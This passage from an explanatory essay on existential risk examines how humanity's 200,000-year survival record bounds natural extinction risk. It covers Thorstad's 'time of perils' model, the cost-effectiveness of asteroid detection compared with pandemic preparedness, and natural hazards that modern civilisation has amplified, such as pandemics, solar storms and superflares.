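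Other organisations use the survival argument without relying on the 2019 paper. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry funded and Snyder-Beattie co-wrote, says the natural record makes extinction from natural events very unlikely in the next 100 years. Its three recommendations concern research on cooling the planet artificially, engineered pandemics, and international support for reducing existential risk. *Existential risk summary* (2019), from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, relies on the same evidence and recommends five funding opportunities in AI safety, biosecurity, emerging technology and forecasting. A note now on the page says the organisation's overall views have not changed. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records $1.67 million in grants that year to ten organisations for work on nuclear weapons,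 biosecurity, advanced AI and other risks.

Ord's table also circulates without the survival argument. The forum post *New infographic based on The Precipice* turned the table into a picture, and one commenter suggested labelling the numbers as global catastrophic risks. Another explained that this term means disasters that kill at least 10% of people, whereas Ord's numbers are for existential catastrophe. Someone who sees only the picture can't tell that the figures for natural risks rest on much better evidence than the figure for AI.

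### How long humanity could last

Longtermists also use natural risk to estimate how much future there is to protect. If people eliminated every human-made risk, natural risk would determine how long humanity could expect to last. At a constant risk of r per century, the expected time to catastrophe is 1/r centuries. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord applied this formula to his own estimates. A natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century gives about 10,000 centuries, or a million years, which he said is roughly how long species typically last. A total risk of 1 in 6 gives about six centuries. Even at 1% per century, humanity could expect only 100 more centuries, far fewer than the 2,000 it has already survived.

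The million years comes from Ord's best guess about natural risk, and the survival record alone supports a much lower figure. An upper bound on the extinction rate sets a lower bound on the expected future. The most conservative upper bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, implies an expected future of at least about 14,000 years, and the less conservative bound of 1 in 87,000 implies at least about 87,000. Both are much longer than six centuries, so Ord's contrast doesn't depend on his exact figure.

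### Thorstad's reply

It seems natural to conclude that the higher the risk is now, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this is often false, using a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. The simplest version assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk per century, r, never changes, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

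V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected to follow. Multiplying the two gives

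f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving an extinction risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%. The level of risk cancels out because, at the higher level, the action is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also likely to die out soon afterwards. If we instead compare equal reductions in percentage points, the work is less valuable when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v, where v is the value of a century of human existence.

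The argument still fails if we assume that future centuries will be better than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% a century and 50v when it is 0.2%, and faster growth widens the gap.

Thorstad's result concerns the total level of risk, so it challenges the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than, say, reducing poverty. It doesn't show that natural risks deserve as much attention as human-made ones. On Ord's figures, removing all natural risk this century would be worth about 0.0006v in this model, and halving human-made risk would be worth about 0.5v. The result also doesn't undermine the argument for protecting people alive today. 80,000 Hours points out that a 3% chance of extinction, with 10 billion people alive, means 300 million expected deaths, and that number does rise with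 the risk.

For the future to be worth vastly more than the present century, risk has to fall later. Many longtermists believe it will. They think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which new technology makes risk high until people learn to manage it. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if risk were 20% a century during the perils and then fell:

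| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The bottom row matches Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century. If we instead use the 2019 ceilings and assume the perils last two centuries, the strictest ceiling gives about 2.3v and the looser one about 14v. So even if people removed all human-made risk after two centuries, the survival record alone would not guarantee that reducing risk now is enormously valuable. We also can't infer from the record whether people will remove that risk. A technological civilisation could remain permanently at a level of risk far above the natural one.

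Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. If nations acted as one, for example, they would count the benefits to everyone instead of only their own citizens. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so counting everyone would make reducing risk at most 20 times as important to them. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of the total risk Ord estimates.

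Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under some conditions this spending drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the risk that worries longtermists comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far. Thorstad does not assess whether advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, a large omission for anyone who expects such AI soon, because doing so would need a separate paper.

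The longtermist argument for reducing risk now doesn't require confidence that risk will later fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7v, 17 times its value if risk were certain to stay high. But nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance, a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well.

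Reducing extinction risk may not be a unique priority, even if the future is long. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that reducing this risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

### Size of risk and priority

In Thorstad's simple model, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century is worth the same whether the danger comes from an asteroid or from AI. The better priority is whichever risk costs less to reduce by that amount. A large risk may offer more cheap ways to reduce it, but it may also be that nobody knows how.

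80,000 Hours judges problems on their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. It estimated that, around 2017, the world spent about $10 million a year on AI safety research, $1 billion on preventing extreme pandemics and at least $1 billion on nuclear security. These figures show why it favoured AI so strongly. It conceded that these problems look less solvable than those in global health, but argued that their scale and neglect more than make up for it.

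Estimates of solvability vary widely. The same article suggests that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which would save the lives of people alive today for about $1,000 each. It also cites a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per life. Lewis assumed a total risk of 1%, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is several times higher, but that explains only a small part of the 300-fold difference. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how much the money would reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work, wrote that it did not have "a strong understanding" of how extra funding would translate into lower risk.

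A smaller risk can rank above a larger one if it is cheaper to reduce, as asteroids show. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 30,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. But astronomers have already dealt with most of the asteroid risk for a few hundred million dollars, through a search programme called Spaceguard. According to Big Think, the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact was about 1 in 200 million a year before the search and is now less than 1 in 15 billion.

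According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems to guard against pandemics would reduce the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. Spaceguard achieved a slightly larger reduction for a five-hundredth of that amount, even if it cost $500 million.

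This comparison overstates Spaceguard's advantage, because finding an asteroid doesn't stop it. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry measures the benefit of a search by the expected value of learning its results. The search was useful because it might have found an asteroid on course for Earth in time for people to deflect it or store food. If such a response had a 10% chance of working, Spaceguard's advantage would fall from about 500 times to about 50 times.

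The result also depends on the pandemic estimate. If the $250 billion removed 1% of Ord's estimated 1 in 30 risk, the reduction would be 1 in 3,000. Pandemic spending would then do slightly better per dollar than Spaceguard, even without discounting Spaceguard's benefit for the difficulty of stopping an asteroid.

Nobody can repeat Spaceguard's success, because the remaining risk this century is less than 1 in 150 million. In the Global Priorities Institute's summary, the estimated benefit per $100 is about 300,000 extra lives for asteroid detection and about 200 million for the pandemic spending, given an expected future population of 10²⁴. Reducing a natural risk can therefore be an excellent priority when people first learn how to do it, but a poor one a few decades later.

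The bound contains no information about what it costs to reduce a risk. In their conclusion, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that reducing natural risks "may still be cost-effective", depending on how much we value future generations. They add that, with limited resources, people may do better to focus on the greater risks that humans create.

Donors can sometimes address natural and human-made risks together. *Global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide for philanthropists, advises them to prioritize engineered threats but to fund measures that would work against any pandemic, including a natural one.

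## Natural hazards that have changed or become newly dangerous

The 2019 bound applies only to natural hazards whose danger has stayed the same or fallen. It can cover a recently discovered hazard, as long as the hazard itself is not new. Scientists discovered gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars, only during the Cold War, but our ancestors had lived with them all along, so the bound covers them. It also covers long-standing hazards that nobody has found yet.

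Other hazards are new because they have become more frequent, or because modern life has made people vulnerable to them. Our ancestors' survival is weak evidence about these hazards, because our ancestors either did not face them or had nothing they could damage.

### A limit on the average

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include a version of their model in which the extinction rate varies. The chance of surviving at least *t* years is then

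P(T ≥ t) = e^(−Θt)

where Θ is the average extinction rate over those years. This is the original formula with an average in place of the constant rate, so survival limits the average and leaves the current rate open.

If the risk of extinction had been zero until 100 years ago and 1% a year since then, humans would have had about a 37% chance of surviving those 100 years (0.99 to the power of 100). The average risk over 200,000 years would be only 1 in 200,000 a year, less than half the looser ceiling of 1 in 87,000. The survival record is therefore compatible with a current risk that would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out in the next century.

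What matters is how long people have been exposed to the danger. If the risk was zero before that, the 2019 method gives these ceilings:

| Time exposed to the danger | Ceiling at relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Ceiling at relative likelihood 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 0.115% a century | 0.69% a century |
| 10,000 years | 2.3% a century | 13% a century |
| 200 years | 68% a century | 99.9% a century |
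| 100 years | 90% a century | over 99.9% a century |

If a natural hazard became dangerous a century ago, we have to study the hazard itself to learn how dangerous it is, as we do with nuclear weapons.

Baum thinks changes in civilisation matter more here than changes in nature, because it would be an unlikely coincidence for natural hazards to intensify just as civilisation emerged. Asteroid impacts have become rarer over the history of the solar system, but too slowly to matter over 200,000 years. Ice ages do come and go on that timescale, and humans have lived through only one or two full cycles, and civilisation through none. But greenhouse gas emissions will probably delay the next ice age by at least 30,000 years.

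### Pandemics

Infectious disease is the clearest example of a natural hazard that people may have made worse. A larger population has more contact with wild animals, and factory farms give pathogens another route into humans. *Understanding the roles of economy and society in the relative risks* notes that animal pathogens rarely cross to people, but that dense, well-connected cities, poverty and poor healthcare help spread those that do.

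In 2018 the risk researcher David Manheim argued that history is a poor guide to the danger of natural pandemics today. As Baum explains it, an ancient pathogen could have killed everyone in one isolated group and then died out, leaving no clear trace for archaeologists. Such a pathogen could now spread around the world. Humanity's past survival therefore does not rule out a high risk of extinction from natural disease today.

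Disease can destroy most of a population. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their people after European diseases arrived, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The only mammal the paper lists as having died out from disease is a species of rat on Christmas Island. The species lived only on that island, which made it easier for a disease to reach every rat. Travel has made it a little easier for a disease to reach every human.

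But the epidemics in the Americas were so deadly partly because several diseases reached people who had no immunity to them. Few populations are that isolated now. Big Think's *Increased air travel may decrease the chances of a global pandemic* describes a study, mostly by Oxford academics, which found that frequent travel can make deadly outbreaks less severe by exposing people to milder strains beforehand. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no disease that combines the lethality of untreated rabies, which kills almost everyone who develops it, with the reach of the 1918 flu, which spread to nearly every human community. They think natural selection is unlikely to produce one.

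Researchers also disagree about whether outbreaks are getting worse. *When models and reality clash* (2024), from the REPPARE research project at the University of Leeds, argues that better detection makes outbreaks look more common, and that their frequency and death toll may now be stable or falling. It criticises one set of simulations for giving very deadly pandemics a much higher probability than history supports.

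Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic severe enough to kill at least 0.1% of humanity has a 1.6% chance of happening each year. COVID-19 passed that threshold. If one in 230 such pandemics caused extinction, natural disease alone would reach the strictest ceiling of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If one in 16,000 did, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a century, Ord's estimate. Far too few severe pandemics are on record to determine which fraction is closer to the truth.

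Ord accepts part of Manheim's argument, which is why he leaves "natural" pandemics out of his natural total. He told Wiblin and colleagues that any division between natural and artificial is hard to make, and that the hazards the survival argument covers were a "convenient place to draw that line". He still partly relies on the survival argument for his pandemic estimate. He thinks travel has made us less safe, while antibiotics, quarantine and an understanding of germs have made us safer, and he guesses that the risk is roughly unchanged. If modern conditions have raised it tenfold, his estimate should be 1 in 1,000 a century, the same as his estimate for nuclear war.

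The 2019 paper has a partial answer to Manheim. Even if modern life has amplified a natural hazard, the bound still limits how dangerous the hazard was before. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Dividing that by the strictest and lowest ceilings in the paper gives the amplification they would have to believe in:

0.001 / (6.9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 14

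0.001 / (1.15 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 870

These multipliers are minimums because they assume that disease once accounted for all the natural risk the bound allows. If disease accounted for less, the true multiplier would have to be higher.

This is a good reply to extreme claims but a weaker one to moderate claims. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is nearly 10% a century, about as high as Ord's estimate for AI. Multiplying the highest ceiling by only about 5, or the lowest by about 290, would match his estimate of 1 in 30 a century for engineered pandemics. Manheim could also accept a very large multiplier. If deadly pathogens used to die out with the isolated groups they infected, their chance of killing everyone was close to zero. Connecting those groups could have made that chance thousands of times higher while leaving it small.

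### Solar storms

Solar storms were almost harmless until people built electrical networks. The Carrington Event of 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of the frequency of storms that large range from once a century to once every 500 years. According to Baum, studies of a repeat today predict up to trillions of dollars in damage and a recovery lasting several years. They don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but nobody had examined that possibility directly.

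Much stronger storms have happened. In 2012 researchers found a sudden rise in radioactive carbon in a Japanese cedar's growth ring from AD 775. Others soon showed that the Sun had caused it by bombarding the atmosphere with high-energy particles. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) lists seven confirmed particle storms of this kind and two candidates in the past 15,000 years, or roughly one every 1,500 years. A strong one can deliver more particles than a thousand years of normal solar activity. Ancient societies did not notice, because the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect people on the ground. Today such a storm could instantly destroy most of the world's satellites.

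At that rate, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 130 of these storms. This is strong evidence that they don't kill everyone, but it doesn't show what one would do to a society that depends on satellites.

The Sun may also be capable of superflares, bursts of light and other radiation far more powerful than any solar flare on record. Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, searched four years of observations of 56,450 stars and found 2,889 flares. They concluded that flares at least 14 times as energetic as the strongest one recorded from the Sun happen about once a century on similar stars. Their rate is much higher than earlier estimates, partly because they included stars with unknown rotation periods, which earlier studies had assumed were inactive. They warn that the flaring stars may differ from the Sun in some undetected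 way. About 30% of the flaring stars are also known to have a companion star, which might be the source of the flares.

Other estimates, compared in the 2026 review, range from one superflare every 130 years on a Sun-like star to one every 6,000 years. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) argues that the Sun flares far less often than the stars in the 2024 sample. Even the storm of AD 775 falls below the paper's threshold for a superflare, and the tree rings examined so far show no sign of one in the past thousand years. But the 2024 study suggests that superflares may rarely come with extreme particle storms, in which case most would leave no trace in tree rings.

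The disagreement over how often the Sun produces superflares matters less for extinction risk than it might seem, because the more common they are, the less deadly each one must be. If the Sun produces one every century, humans have survived about 2,000 of them, so the average chance of extinction per flare must be below about 0.1% at the one-in-ten standard. If it produces one every 6,000 years, humans have survived only about 33, and the limit rises to 7%. Humanity's long survival is not evidence that power grids would withstand a superflare, because grids have existed for less than 200 years.

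### Asteroid explosions and eruptions

Every few years to every few decades, a small asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with as much force as a nuclear weapon. These explosions could not have threatened the species before 1945, but now someone could mistake one for an attack and retaliate. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor explosion prompted some kind of military reaction. Solar storms can cause similar confusion. In 1967 one interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

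Nobody knows how likely such an incident is to start a war. As an illustration, if the chance were 1 in 1,000 each time, a rate of seven incidents in 28 years, or 25 a century, would imply about a 2.5% chance of an accidental nuclear war per century. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, as the 2019 paper supposes, the extinction risk would be 1 in 40,000 a century. That is 25 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, but a fortieth of his estimate for nuclear war. Any estimate of nuclear risk that includes false alarms should already count this risk.

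Large volcanic eruptions have always been dangerous, but recent research on the biggest ones is fairly reassuring about the risk of extinction. Early climate models suggested that the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago cooled the world by 8–17°C. A 2021 study found less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found evidence that people in India also survived the eruption.

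Eruptions that early humans would barely have noticed can badly damage modern economies. In 2010 the eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed the airspace over much of northern Europe, though it ejected about one twenty-thousandth as much material as Toba. Baum cites research that identifies seven places where a moderate eruption could do global damage, including Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced electronics, and the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route.

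### Collapse as against extinction

Most of Baum's examples are more likely to bring down civilisation than to kill everyone. *No Place to Hide?* describes how a severe pandemic, natural or engineered, could do this. Hospitals fail, essential workers die or stay at home, supply chains break down, and famine may follow. These effects could kill far more people than the disease itself. Early humans had no supply chains, so their survival isn't evidence of how well ours would hold up.

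Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. If we treat the absence of a global collapse in that time as a survival record, the highest risk that would still leave a one-in-ten chance of such a record is 2.3% a century, 20 times the equivalent figure for extinction. Modern industrial society has existed for only about 200 years, so the same calculation gives 68% a century.

How much this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be in the long run. Baum uses w for the moral weight of a collapse, meaning the expected long-run value it destroys as a fraction of what extinction would destroy. w is close to 0 if survivors would almost certainly rebuild, and close to 1 if they almost certainly wouldn't. Suppose natural hazards have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction this century and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a collapse. The risk of collapse then matters as much as the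 risk of extinction if w is 0.01, and ten times as much if w is 0.1.

Ord and Bostrom think survivors of a collapse would very probably recover, while Baum and several co-authors were less optimistic in a 2019 paper. Neither side has much evidence, because a modern global civilisation has never collapsed. Baum concludes that it would be a mistake to assume w is close to 0 or 1. The question is simpler for people who care mainly about the near future, because a disaster that kills half of humanity is roughly half as bad as one that kills everyone.

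A higher w does not automatically favour work on natural risks, because nuclear wars and engineered pandemics are also more likely to cause a collapse than extinction and would also become more important. But the argument from 200,000 years of survival would then cover less of what matters. Forecasts for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity also suggest this, since they show a much smaller gap between natural and human-made causes than Ord's table does.

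Baum concedes an important part of the survival argument, that we almost certainly wouldn't be here if some natural hazard, known or unknown, were both frequent and impossible to survive. The only known natural hazard he considers unsurvivable is a nearby stellar explosion, which has a chance of about 3 in a billion a year. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not estimate whether natural risks are larger or smaller than human-made ones.

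### Are amplified hazards natural or human-made?

Ord answers the worry that modern humanity is more vulnerable by arguing that people are now more widely spread and better equipped. This reply is strong for hazards that mostly do regional damage or shorten growing seasons, but weaker for pandemics, since travel between continents spreads disease. Technology also has limits. Ord pointed out that nobody has ever observed the build-up to a super-eruption, so scientists who saw magma moving under Yellowstone could not say whether an eruption was one year away or 70. Wiblin's notes on *The Precipice* add that no known method could deflect an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

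Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a different reply, which applies even if modern life has made us more fragile. If human activity raises the risk from a natural hazard to more than twice the ceiling, then human activity must account for most of that risk. Suppose the risk from natural disease were 2% a century. At most 0.69 percentage points of that could predate modern conditions, so people would be responsible for at least 1.31 points, or about two-thirds.

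The arithmetic is right, and it supports the version of the conclusion that says most of today's extinction risk would not exist without modern civilisation, unless the total is very low. But the reply makes that version very hard to refute. If the risk from a natural hazard turned out to be far above the ceiling, it would count as mostly human-made, so no discovery about pandemics or solar storms could show that natural risks are greater than human-made ones.

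Dividing the blame between natural and human causes is also somewhat arbitrary. When a solar storm destroys a power grid, the damage would not have occurred without both the storm and the grid. Baum suggests it may be better to abandon the distinction altogether. He favours measures that help in many kinds of disaster, such as hardening infrastructure, making communities more self-sufficient and planning for emergencies.

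Whether such hazards are classified as natural or human-made matters most to people who use the argument to choose what to work on. Counting a natural pandemic as "human-made" because human activity amplified it does not show that AI or engineered pathogens deserve more attention than disease surveillance.

Counting natural pandemics as natural risks makes little difference on Ord's estimates. It would double the natural total to 1 in 5,000 a century, still hundreds of times lower than his total for human-made risks. His estimate for natural pandemics would have to be more than 300 times too low before they rivalled engineered ones. The survival record can't exclude an error that large, because it doesn't show how much modern life has amplified the danger. The review *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median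 participant put the chance of a natural pandemic causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.05%, five times Ord's figure, and the chance of one killing more than a billion people at 5%.
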